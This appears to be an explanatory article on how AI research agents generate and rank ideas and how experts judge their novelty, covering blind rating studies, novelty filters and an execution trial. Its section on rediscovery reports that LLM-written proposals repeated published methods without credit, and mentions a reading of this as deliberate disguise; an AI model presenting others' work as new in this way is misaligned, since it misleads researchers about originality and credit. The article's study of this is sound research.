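# Novelty judgments and unacknowledged rediscovery in AI-generated research

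## What counts as a new idea, and how AI research systems choose among ideas

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write research proposals that set out a problem, a method and experiments. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) reported that specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, rated such proposals as more novel than those of fellow researchers. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) generated more proposals with the same code and asked experts to look for their sources. They found that a sizeable share repeated published methods without credit, as did two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had released as examples.

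Both findings can be true, because "novel" has more than one meaning and the two groups of experts had different jobs. AI research systems produce more ideas than anyone can test. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), mentions one system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Many systems use a judgment of novelty to help choose which ideas get money and computing time, so the ambiguity in the word has practical consequences.

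### Three meanings of "novel"

A reader who calls an idea novel may mean only that they have not come across it before. One reviewer in the study by Si and colleagues praised a proposal as an idea "that I have not heard of before". Another called a combination of two well-studied techniques reasonably novel if nobody had already combined them, and said they knew of no such work. Both reviewers were describing what they knew, and a reviewer who had read different papers might have scored the same text lower.

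Absence from the published record is a stronger property. It depends on which documents are considered and at what date. One matching paper is enough to disprove it, but no search can fully prove it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this definition to test automated novelty checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They rewrite a published paper as a fresh-looking proposal and supply it with a fixed list of earlier papers. The same proposal counts as known when the original paper is on the list and as new when it is removed.

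An idea can also be only partly new. Liu and colleagues argue that the single claim is the natural unit for judging novelty, since most papers, even very original ones, are not new in every contribution. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research ideas, likewise scores the novelty of the problem, method, scenario and insight separately. An old method applied to a new problem would score high on the problem and low on the method, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

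Finally, an idea can be new in a way that matters. Absence from the literature is not enough for this. For example, probably nobody has tried adjusting a chatbot's confidence by the phase of the moon, but that doesn't make the idea important. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of benchmarks, therefore distinguishes novelty (how an idea differs from existing work) from feasibility (whether anyone can carry out its steps) and value (how important the contribution would be).

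Rating forms do not always separate whether an idea is new from whether it is interesting. Si and colleagues had separate questions for feasibility, excitement and expected effectiveness, but their novelty question asked whether an idea was "creative and different from existing works on the topic, and brings fresh insights". On its scale of 1 to 10, a 1 depends only on existing work and means that many identical ideas exist. The choice between a 5 and a 6 depends on whether the idea differs enough from existing work to justify a new paper. A 10 requires an idea that differs from everything before it in an interesting and clever way. The form encouraged reviewers to search online for related work but did not require it, so a high score could be based on a thorough search or on a reviewer's memory.

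### Rediscovery, missing citation and plagiarism

Two researchers can arrive at the same method with no contact between them. Such independent rediscovery has long been common in science and involves no wrongdoing. The concept is harder to apply to an LLM, because the model may have processed the earlier paper during training. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to consider only papers available by April 2024, which they give as the training cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the proposals. Any source the experts found could therefore have been in the training data. An outsider cannot easily check whether it was, or whether the model drew on it.

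A missing citation is a defect in the document whether the author knew the earlier work and left it out or never looked for it. Adding the reference credits the earlier work but narrows the claim to novelty. In AI-generated proposals, a missing citation is weak evidence about where the idea came from, because the template that Si and colleagues gave to their program and to the human writers has no field for references. Asking for references may not help much. When Gupta and Pruthi tried it in a handful of cases, the models mostly cited a few well-known papers.

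Plagiarism of ideas means presenting another person's method or result as new without credit, even if every sentence is freshly worded. People disagree about whether it requires intent. Gupta and Pruthi go by overlap alone, on a five-point scale:

- 5: the proposed method maps one-to-one onto the method of one or two earlier papers
- 4: a significant part of the method mixes elements of two or three earlier works
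- 3: the method has a decent similarity to existing ones, without an exact match
- 2: the resemblance is very slight
- 1: the proposal is completely original

They count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism, reasoning that academic publishing would treat that much uncredited overlap the same way. Their wording about intent varies. They write of "inadvertent plagiarism" in one place, but elsewhere suggest that a model's careful rewording of a known method could be read as adversarial behaviour. Their scale cannot show whether the overlap was intentional, because an innocent rediscovery would also score a 5.

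Unacknowledged rediscovery is a more neutral term for what such a scale detects. It means work that repeats a published method or result without citing it, whatever the cause. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to pay for the experiments, since the result is already in print, but it matters a good deal for assigning blame. The usual rules for doing so fit AI-generated work badly. Si and colleagues point out that credit for an AI-generated idea could go to the developers of the model, the designers of the system around it or the researchers who use the output, and that the idea's origins are hard to trace.

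### An idea-generation agent, step by step

An idea-generation agent is a program that uses an LLM to read papers, write many research ideas and rank them. Si and colleagues built one, and later studies reuse its code or its ideas. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and handles one topic at a time. The seven topics were all about prompting, which means wording instructions to a language model. One was prompting methods that reduce factual errors.

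The agent starts by collecting literature. The model writes queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and can search by keyword, look up a particular paper or fetch a paper's references. It uses the results of earlier queries to write new ones. The agent keeps the top 20 papers per query and stops when it has 120. The model then scores every paper from 1 to 10 for relevance to the topic, for whether it reports computational experiments, and for how likely it is to inspire new projects.

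Next the model writes 4,000 short "seed ideas" on the topic. The prompt includes six examples that the researchers summarised by hand from published papers. It also includes the titles of all ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat them. About half the time, the agent adds the titles and abstracts of ten papers that it draws at random from the 20 best. Si and colleagues generated so many ideas because they expected only a small fraction to be any good, and they relied on the later ranking to find those.

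Many of the seeds say nearly the same thing, so the agent removes near-duplicates. A small neural network converts each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the agent computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The agent treats two ideas as duplicates if the value is above 0.8, a threshold that the researchers set after inspecting examples. About 5% of the seeds remain after this step, or some 200 per topic. The step compares the agent's ideas only with one another, so a seed that duplicates a published paper is kept as long as it does not duplicate another seed.

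The model then expands each surviving seed into a full proposal, with a problem statement, a motivation, a method, an experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

To approximate expert judgment when ranking proposals, the researchers collected 1,200 submissions about language models to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, along with their review scores and decisions. Models were poor at predicting a paper's score directly but better at judging which of two papers had been accepted. With the papers rewritten as proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent therefore ranks proposals with a Swiss tournament, which pairs proposals with similar running scores and gives the winner of each comparison a point. After five rounds, every proposal has a score between 0 and 5. For 200 proposals, this takes about 500 comparisons,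 whereas comparing all possible pairs would take 19,900. When the method was tested on the ICLR papers, the top ten after five rounds had an average review score of 6.42, and the bottom ten averaged 4.69.

The novelty filter retrieves the ten papers most relevant to a proposal, and the model compares the proposal with each in turn. The filter discards the proposal if the model judges it equivalent to any of them. A second filter discards proposals that need too much labour or hardware, or whose assumptions conflict. Si and colleagues say both filters run after ideas are expanded into full proposals, while Gupta and Pruthi list the novelty filter last, after the tournament. The filtering removes only about 1% of proposals, so the novelty filter has little effect on how many remain in either position.

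This procedure starts from 28,000 seed ideas across seven topics, and Si and colleagues took 49 proposals from the top of the ranking for their reviewers. Their first author also chose a second set of 49 by hand from the agent's output, and only 17 proposals appeared in both sets. The reviewers therefore scored heavily selected proposals, and their scores are only a loose guide to the agent's typical idea. Gupta and Pruthi ran a smaller version with the same ranking and filter, using 500 seeds per topic, which left 138 distinct ideas.

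### Where other systems put the novelty check

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners, proposes research ideas, writes code, runs experiments and drafts the paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced it, includes a prompt requiring the model to rate each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) also describe a literature check, in which the system runs up to ten rounds of searches on Semantic Scholar and discards ideas too close to existing work before it runs any experiments. They name the uncredited reuse of other people's ideas among the risks of automated research.

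*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent trial of the system, reports that only the yes-or-no label from the literature check affects what happens next, not the score the system gives its own idea. A newer version of the system searches the literature while drafting ideas and gives no separate verdict. Liu and colleagues report that a person picks which idea to run. A wrong pick wastes a fair amount of time, since a complete run takes from several hours to more than 15, according to Yamada and colleagues.

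Liu and colleagues surveyed 17 such systems and found novelty judgments of very different kinds. The table gives six of them.

| System | Form of the judgment | Basis for comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | Yes or no | Up to ten rounds of searches | Discards known ideas before experiments |
| CoI-Agent | Yes or no, naming the similar paper | Up to three searches, five papers each | Sends the idea back for rewriting |
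| ResearchAgent | Originality rating from 1 to 5 | No search at the time of rating | Guides revision, never rejects |
| AutoResearchClaw | Score for keyword overlap | Live search of several databases | Advises a human |
| Robin | Pairwise ranking, with novelty as one of five criteria | Literature report prepared beforehand | Orders candidates for laboratory tests |
| AI Co-Scientist | Quick review, then a fuller one | The model's own knowledge, then a literature search | Discards known ideas at the quick review |

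Small design choices can affect a novelty judgment as much as the model does. The AI Scientist treats an idea as not novel if it reaches no decision after ten rounds, while CoI-Agent treats an idea as novel if its search returns nothing. An idea worded so unusually that a keyword search finds few matches could therefore fail in the first system and pass in the second.

### What a selection signal has to carry

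A selection signal is any score used to decide which ideas go forward. Its worth depends on how closely it tracks the outcome that the person choosing cares about, such as whether the method works or whether the result is really new. A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that the scores and the true quality of ideas both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them. Someone who picks the top-scoring idea out of n can then expect a quality of

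r × m(n)

standard deviations above the average, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 200 proposals m is about 2.75. A perfect score gains all of that, a score with r = 0.2 gains 0.55, and a score with r = 0 delivers an average idea. Writing more ideas is a poor substitute for a better score: going from 200 to 4,000 distinct proposals raises m only to about 3.6, and when r is zero it gains nothing at all.

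The same logic applies to yes-or-no checks. Liu and colleagues score a check by taking the share of copies it catches and subtracting the share of new ideas it wrongly rejects (the false alarm rate). A strict check that rejects 95% of copies and 95% of new ideas scores zero, and the ideas that pass contain the same proportion of copies as the original set.

A ranking method can work on one kind of material and poorly on another. The tournament ranker of Si and colleagues separated strong ICLR papers from weak ones. The researchers then tested whether it could tell the highest-scored quarter of the human and AI ideas in their own study from the lowest-scored quarter, using experts' scores. It was right 53.3% of the time, barely above chance. The experts agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time on a similar test, so the ranker's low figure may reflect noise in the human scores as much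 as a fault in the ranker. Neither figure measures how well the ideas worked in practice, because nobody had yet run the experiments.

A weak signal would most obviously pick up plausibility instead, and LLMs produce many plausible ideas. One of the agent's seed ideas is titled "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting". Despite the physics in the title, the procedure is to have a model answer a question as several imaginary experts, attach a confidence to each answer and estimate uncertainty from the spread. Readers can't tell from the title whether the method works or has already been published. Zhang and colleagues rank what an evaluation can show on a five-level ladder, with surface plausibility at the bottom and scientific contribution at the top. Kong and colleagues conclude that AI systems produce plausible research faster than they can verify it. Si and colleagues worried about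 their own ratings because ideas that sound novel and exciting might not turn into successful projects, and they planned a second study in which researchers would carry the ideas out.

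## Blind ratings in which experts scored AI ideas as more novel

Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each and 79 researchers to review proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI agent had written them. The reviewers scored the agent's proposals about 0.8 points higher for novelty than the human-written ones, on a scale of 1 to 10. Si and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2025, and most later rating studies cite it.

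### The set-up

The researchers recruited people through Slack groups, social media and a conference. Participants needed at least one paper at a major AI venue. Most writers were PhD students, and most reviewers were PhD students or postdocs. Of the 79 reviewers, 72 had already reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. Of the 104 participants, 24 both wrote and reviewed, but nobody reviewed their own idea. Writers had ten days and earned $300, with another $1,000 for each of the five highest-scoring ideas. Reviewers earned $25 per review.

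Much of the design guards against misleading differences between the human and AI proposals. If the agent preferred safer topics than people do, for example, reviewers' scores might reflect the topics rather than the ideas. Each writer therefore chose one of the seven topics, and the agent supplied a proposal on the same one. Factuality drew the most proposals (11), followed by multilingual tasks (10), coding (9), uncertainty (6), safety (5), and bias and mathematics (4 each).

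Writing style could also reveal whether a person or the AI wrote a proposal. The human writers and the agent followed the same template and sample proposal, and an LLM then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. The first author checked each human proposal for content lost in the rewrite. In a small test, experts distinguished AI proposals from human ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

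Lighter editing makes it easier to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a plan. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, used a common template but only corrected the spelling and grammar of the human-written plans. Their reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones.

The reviewers recruited by Si and colleagues scored three sets of 49 proposals: those by the researchers, those that the agent ranked highest, and those that the first author picked by hand from the agent's output. The hand-picked set was meant to estimate how good the agent's ideas could be with better ranking. Two to four reviewers scored each proposal, and every reviewer had at least one human and one AI proposal. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review and gave five scores, with written reasons.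 In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to argue that a method was not novel.

### What the reviewers scored

The table shows the average scores when every review counts separately. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the human proposals.

| Score, from 1 to 10 | Human | AI, ranked by the agent | AI, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64* | 5.81* |
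| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19* | 5.46* |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34* |

The human column is based on 119 reviews and each AI column on 109. The counts add up to more than 298 because 17 proposals are in both AI sets, so their reviews are counted twice. The two AI columns are therefore not independent of each other.

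The median novelty score was 5 for human proposals, just short of the form's threshold for a new paper, and 6 for both sets of AI proposals, just enough to pass it.

Counting every review separately could exaggerate the evidence, since several reviews concern the same proposal. Si and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with one average score per proposal. Human proposals averaged 4.86 for novelty, the agent's top-ranked ones 5.62 and the hand-picked ones 5.78. Both AI averages remained significantly higher than the human average.

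Some reviewers are also more generous than others, so the researchers compared the novelty scores that each reviewer gave to human and AI proposals. The AI proposals still scored higher. The average difference was 0.94 points among the 70 reviewers who had scored both human proposals and the agent's top-ranked ones, and 0.86 points among the 65 who had scored both human proposals and the hand-picked set.

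A gap of this size still leaves a lot of overlap. With one score per proposal, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 1.33 points, so the gap between human and top-ranked AI proposals is

(5.62 − 4.86) / 1.33 ≈ 0.57

standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an AI proposal drawn at random would outscore a random human proposal about 66% of the time. The human proposal would win the other third.

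The AI proposals had a less clear advantage on the other scores. Reviewers found the agent's top-ranked proposals significantly more exciting than the human ones in two of the three analyses, but not in the one that used a single score per proposal. They found the hand-picked set significantly more exciting in all three. AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher on expected effectiveness throughout, but none of those differences was significant. The researchers say their study was too small to determine whether the AI ideas' greater novelty came with lower feasibility. On the overall score, the agent's top-ranked proposals never did significantly better than the human proposals. The hand-picked set did significantly better in two analyses and narrowly missed significance in the third.

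The written comments fit this pattern. Reviewers often described human proposals as modest extensions of known techniques, aimed at common problems and datasets. One wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." Reviewers complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets, left out obvious comparisons or relied on doubtful assumptions. One AI proposal called for further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, even though the agent had been told to consider feasibility.

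An AI proposal could score well despite such problems. "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", a plan for improving how models handle languages with little training data, averaged 6.7 for its overall score, though one reviewer asked how anyone would compute the weighted sum in its "Constellation Formation" step.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The human proposals were probably not the writers' best work. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they came up with the idea on the spot, and the other 12 had theirs before the study. The writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task. They ranked their ideas at around the top 43% of past ideas they had worked on, close to their own median.

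The agent, by contrast, wrote thousands of ideas on each topic and submitted only those it ranked highest. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the study as a comparison of particular ways of generating and selecting ideas. The result is still meaningful, because an agent that can write 4,000 ideas in the time a researcher needs for one has a real advantage, and it would be odd to forbid the agent from using it. But the result cannot show that AI ideas seem more novel than the ones researchers would choose for their next project. Si and colleagues recognised this problem, and in July 2024 they stored AI ideas on 23 topics to compare later with papers accepted at that year's EMNLP, a leading conference in natural language processing.

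The AI proposals were also longer. Those the agent selected itself averaged 1,186 words, against 902 for the human proposals. Extra detail may make an idea look more developed. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough sense of how much length matters. In that study, 105 computer scientists compared pairs of AI proposals. When the two systems behind a pair were about equally strong, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of cases, depending on the criterion. If length worked the same way in the 2024 study, it could explain part of the novelty gap but probably not all of it. Length is also hard to separate from substance, since a longer proposal may contain more of the details a reviewer needs.

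The researchers' expectations are a smaller concern. The first author expected AI to do better, while the other two expected no difference. The first author also chose the hand-picked set, so its scores reflect one person's taste. However, the ideas the agent selected itself had nearly as large a novelty advantage.

Each reviewer saw fewer than four proposals on average, too few to notice that the agent kept returning to the same few ideas. About 95% of its seed ideas were near-duplicates. A reviewer who read only one of dozens of versions of a proposal could still find it novel. The scores therefore apply to single proposals and don't measure how inventive the agent is overall.

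The study covered only prompting research, which the team chose because it needs little computing hardware and because others could later carry out the ideas quickly. The researchers expected their method to work in other fields but warned that the results might differ.

### How far reviewers and AI judges agreed

Reviewers agreed on which ideas were good only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of all proposals, and checked whether the other half would have sorted those proposals the same way. Averaged over 20 random splits, the two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. By the same measure, reviewers agreed 66.0% of the time in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, another leading conference, and 71.9% on submissions about language models to ICLR 2024.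 Conference reviewers read finished papers with results, which probably makes agreement easier.

The novelty scores were similarly noisy. Individual scores for human proposals had a standard deviation of 1.79. If reviewers of the same proposal had agreed no more than reviewers of different proposals, averaging the two or three reviews of each proposal would have reduced the standard deviation to about 1.2. It fell to 1.26, so most of the spread came from differences between reviewers rather than between proposals. The averaged scores for the agent's top-ranked proposals had a standard deviation of 1.39, which suggests somewhat more agreement.

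Low agreement among reviewers does not invalidate the average difference. Random disagreement makes a real gap between two groups harder to detect, and the study still detected one. Low agreement is a problem when using the scores to choose individual projects, because a proposal that two reviewers scored 7 might easily have received a 5 from two others.

Reviewers' overall scores also correlated much more strongly with novelty (0.725) and excitement (0.854) than with feasibility (0.097), so in this study they are a poor guide to whether anyone could carry out an idea. Novelty and excitement were closely correlated (0.719), which is unsurprising because the novelty question asked about creativity and fresh insights. Novelty correlated less with expected effectiveness (0.357) and hardly at all with feasibility (−0.073).

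Si and colleagues tested how well five LLM judges could distinguish the top-scoring quarter of proposals from the bottom quarter. The best was the agent's own ranker, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was right 53.3% of the time. The same model reached 51.7% when it scored proposals directly. GPT-4o reached 50.0% with direct scores and 45.0% with pairwise comparisons, and the automated reviewer from The AI Scientist reached 43.3%. The test used roughly 70 proposals, so chance alone could easily move a judge's result by six points in either direction, and none of the five was clearly different from a coin flip.

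Newer AI judges agree with experts more often. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models against their experts' votes, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with the experts on novelty in 68.5% of cases. The experts agreed with one another in only 54.4% of cases, though that figure comes from the smaller set of pairs that more than one expert judged.

The model is not necessarily a better judge than the experts. Si and colleagues had warned that an AI judge might be more consistent than people but rely on misleading cues, which would replace random error with systematic error. Length may be one such cue, since the LLM judges in *Ideation Arena* chose the longer proposal in up to 62% of their decisions between systems of similar strength.

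### Later studies that rated only AI ideas

Several teams have since collected expert ratings of ideas from newer models, some on a much larger scale. Many of these studies only compare the novelty of ideas from different AI systems, so they cannot confirm that experts find AI ideas more novel than human ones.

The largest study is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first released as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. The researchers invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI hypotheses based on their own papers. A total of 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for ideas from 26 models. Each set covered novelty, feasibility, the probability that the hypothesis was true, and willingness to adopt it. The researchers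 also extracted the scientists' own hypotheses to measure similarity, but did not ask anyone to rate them. Ratings were around the middle of the scale in every field, and social scientists gave the lowest novelty scores.

In the survey, scientists rated an AI idea as less novel, but more feasible and probable, the closer it was to their own hypothesis. An increase of 0.1 in the cosine similarity between the two went with a drop of about 0.3 points in novelty on the nine-point scale. People find their own ideas familiar, so a novelty rating depends on who is reading, and an idea that repeats a paper the rater doesn't know may be rated no less novel for it.

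Scientists in this survey weighed an idea's qualities differently from the 2024 reviewers. Their willingness to adopt an idea rose by 0.31 points for each extra point of probability, but by only 0.12 for each point of novelty. The question may explain some of the difference, because someone deciding whether to adopt a hypothesis in their own research has more reason to care whether it is true than someone scoring a stranger's proposal for $25. The fields also differed, and a failed experiment in biology costs more than a failed prompt. LLM judges' scores correlated poorly with the scientists' ratings, with a correlation of at most 0.35 on any quality.

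*Ideation Arena* shows how much the choice of model matters. Chen and colleagues collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons of proposals from 14 models and from five agent designs, each run on two models. They converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first for novelty with 1,209 points, while the older GPT-4o had 881. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means GPT-5.1 would win about 87% of novelty comparisons against GPT-4o, counting a draw as half a win.

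Building an agent around a model did not reliably make the model's ideas seem more novel. AI-Researcher raised the novelty rating of DeepSeek V3.2 from 1,082 to 1,203, but the other four agents lowered it, including SciMON, which its developers designed to increase novelty. However, Chen and colleagues had disabled literature searches in all the agents, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

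The experts were similarly restricted to a supplied list of papers and their own knowledge, and were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers had built each task from the references of a real published paper, so they could check whether systems whose proposals came closer to that paper received lower novelty ratings. They found almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.08 across systems. This suggests that the experts' novelty votes did not reflect closeness to published work, which a search for rediscovery needs to measure. Because similarity in this test is a matter of degree, the result does not show that any proposal copied the paper.

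In a smaller study, *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts each rated five proposals, one from each of five AI workflows. Workflows modelled on Google's Co-Scientist and built on Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.17 for a simpler one that repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft. With only six ratings per workflow, one unusual rater or seed idea could change the order. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, the abstract gives a score of 4.17 for workflows that break a problem into parts, but the results give 3.83 for the one that does this.

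Saraogi and colleagues interpret the high scores as evidence that multi-step workflows can reduce plagiarism, although they did not search for earlier papers. The ratings cannot support that claim, because experts in the 2024 study also gave high novelty scores, and some of the proposals in that study turned out to have close published precedents.

Two other small studies have the same gap. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a paper on Google's system for generating hypotheses, experts rated outputs for 11 research goals they had written. Co-Scientist averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty, ahead of three other AI models. The instructions defined novelty as not having been published, as far as the expert knew. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports 40 blind reviews by ten paid raters, who compared ideas from four methods. Neither study compared AI ideas with human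 ones.

### Later studies with a human comparison

The few later studies that include human work do not reproduce the novelty advantage that AI ideas had in the 2024 study. Experts in these studies also rated different things than the 2024 experts did, so none is a straightforward replication.

Two studies found that experts scored human and AI work about equally. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2026), physicists rated how interesting they found ideas for collaborations. In a study by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, physicists rated one-page plans for projects in their field. In two other studies, experts preferred the human work. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions that the researchers had reconstructed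 from published papers. In a small blind check in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one expert compared AI ideas with ideas that the researchers treated as validated examples of novelty.

| Study | Human side | AI side | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Krenn | 148 ideas by seven PhD students | 100 ideas by GPT-4, 160 by GPT-5.2 | Six research group leaders | Interest out of 5: human 2.47, GPT-4 2.50, GPT-5.2 2.58 |
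| Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues | 8 project plans | 24 project plans | Four physicists | Quality out of 5: human 3.52, AI 3.51 |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Questions from a set of 1,434, based on 746 papers | Five questions per task from each model | Domain experts | Experts preferred the questions from papers |
| *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* | 30 validated ideas | 30 generated ideas | One expert | The expert chose the validated idea every time |

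The physics results provide little evidence about novelty itself, because Gu and Krenn asked about interest. They distinguish the two because an idea can be new but too obscure to be engaging. Their PhD students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, while the models could draw on everything in their training data. That should have favoured the models, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Gu and Krenn call this comparison a sanity check. In their much larger main survey, 110 group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,451 AI ideas but no human ideas. The average interest score was 2.40 out of 5, and the most common score was 1.

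In the other physics study, a human expert supplied the title, background and goal of each project, so the AI only had to plan the work. Human reviewers scored each plan's clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. Two AI models also scored the plans and rated the AI-written ones about a point higher than the human ones, but the human reviewers showed no such preference.

Sinhahajari and colleagues found a similar split on novelty between LLM judges and human experts. The LLM judges often scored model-written research questions above those from real papers, and did so more often when they saw both together. The human experts came to the opposite conclusion, finding many of the models' questions too narrow or too closely tied to a single paper, dataset or measurement.

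AI judges sometimes prefer human work. In *Sparks of Science* (2025), which relied mostly on LLM judges, human hypotheses won 80% to 90% of comparisons on overall quality against those from several models, including small ones.

The perfect score in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* needs careful interpretation because the 30 pairs are not a random sample of AI ideas. The researchers chose 25 of them because an LLM judge had got them wrong. They asked the expert to justify each choice in writing and to cite relevant earlier work where possible. The expert spent about five hours on the task, or ten minutes per pair, and judged none of the 30 generated ideas novel.

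The choice of human ideas may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In 2024, the human ideas were fairly ordinary and volunteers had mostly thought of them for the occasion, while the AI ideas had been heavily selected. Sinhahajari and colleagues instead favored the human side by taking its questions from journal and conference papers among the most cited 10% in their subfield. These questions had already passed their authors' own judgment and peer review and attracted other researchers' attention, so it would be surprising if experts did not prefer them to a model's first suggestions.

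## A randomised trial in which researchers carried the ideas out

Reviewers in the 2024 rating study saw only written plans, so they had to guess whether the methods would work. To test those guesses, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the same pool. The AI ideas in this sample had initially scored significantly higher than the human ones for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored lower on average than the human ones on all four.

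*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects grow out of earlier ones, describes the trial as a response to a weakness in the first study, which was that experts had hardly agreed on which proposals were good. The team presented *The Ideation-Execution Gap* at ICLR in 2026.

### How the trial worked

Participants named their preferred topics, and the team randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics. They could therefore work on something they knew, but couldn't choose the most promising idea. Of those who finished their projects, 24 worked on an AI idea and 19 on a human one, without knowing which kind they had. The team registered its design and hypotheses in advance.

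Participants had three months to run the experiments, write a paper of at least four pages and submit their code. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and the team covered their computing costs. They could keep and publish the project, which gave them a reason to do it well. On average they spent 112.6 hours on a human idea and 93.7 on an AI idea.

The rules allowed changes to the experiments, such as a different dataset, but no substantial change to the proposed method. The team checked every change. They ended and excluded one project because its idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the details of the method.

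Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, without knowing where the ideas came from. They read both the paper and the code and averaged 52.5 minutes per review, compared with 32 minutes in 2024. The new form kept the 1-to-10 scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and added one for soundness, which covers whether the methods and experiments are technically correct.

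Reviewers saw an outline of the original idea only after giving the paper an overall score, and then judged how faithfully the paper followed it. Faithfulness averaged 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. Careless work on the AI ideas is therefore unlikely to explain their lower scores.

Two of the eight example papers in the appendix reveal the source of the idea in their acknowledgements. One credits the AI agent, and the other thanks the researcher who came up with the idea. Si and colleagues describe the reviews as blind, so reviewers presumably saw versions without these notes. If reviewers did see them, some might have marked an idea down because an AI had produced it.

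### What happened to the scores

The table gives average scores before and after execution, with each idea counted once. "Extra fall" is how much more the AI ideas' scores fell than the human ideas' scores.

| Score, from 1 to 10 | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | Extra fall for AI | p-value of extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
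| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

AI ideas lost 1.05 points for novelty, 1.76 for excitement, 1.88 for effectiveness and 1.98 overall. Human ideas lost only 0.01 for novelty and 0.05 for effectiveness, and gained 0.08 for excitement, but their overall score fell by 0.63.

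The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. When each idea's ratings are averaged, none of the differences after execution is significant (p = 0.59 for novelty, 0.27 for effectiveness, and 0.175 for both excitement and the overall score).

When every review is counted separately, human ideas score significantly higher than AI ideas on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall, but still not on novelty. As in the 2024 study, counting reviews separately can exaggerate the evidence. This analysis also used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction and reach significance more easily. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed results do not confirm their registered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ after execution.

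The extra fall is simply the AI lead before execution plus the human lead afterwards. For novelty, this gives

(5.78 − 4.91) + (4.90 − 4.73) = 0.87 + 0.17 = 1.04

so more than four-fifths of the result comes from the lead that the AI ideas had at the start. For effectiveness, the two parts are 1.17 and 0.66. Si and colleagues argue that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. That works well only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together, and in this trial they were only weakly correlated. The comparison reaches significance mainly because it adds the two leads together.

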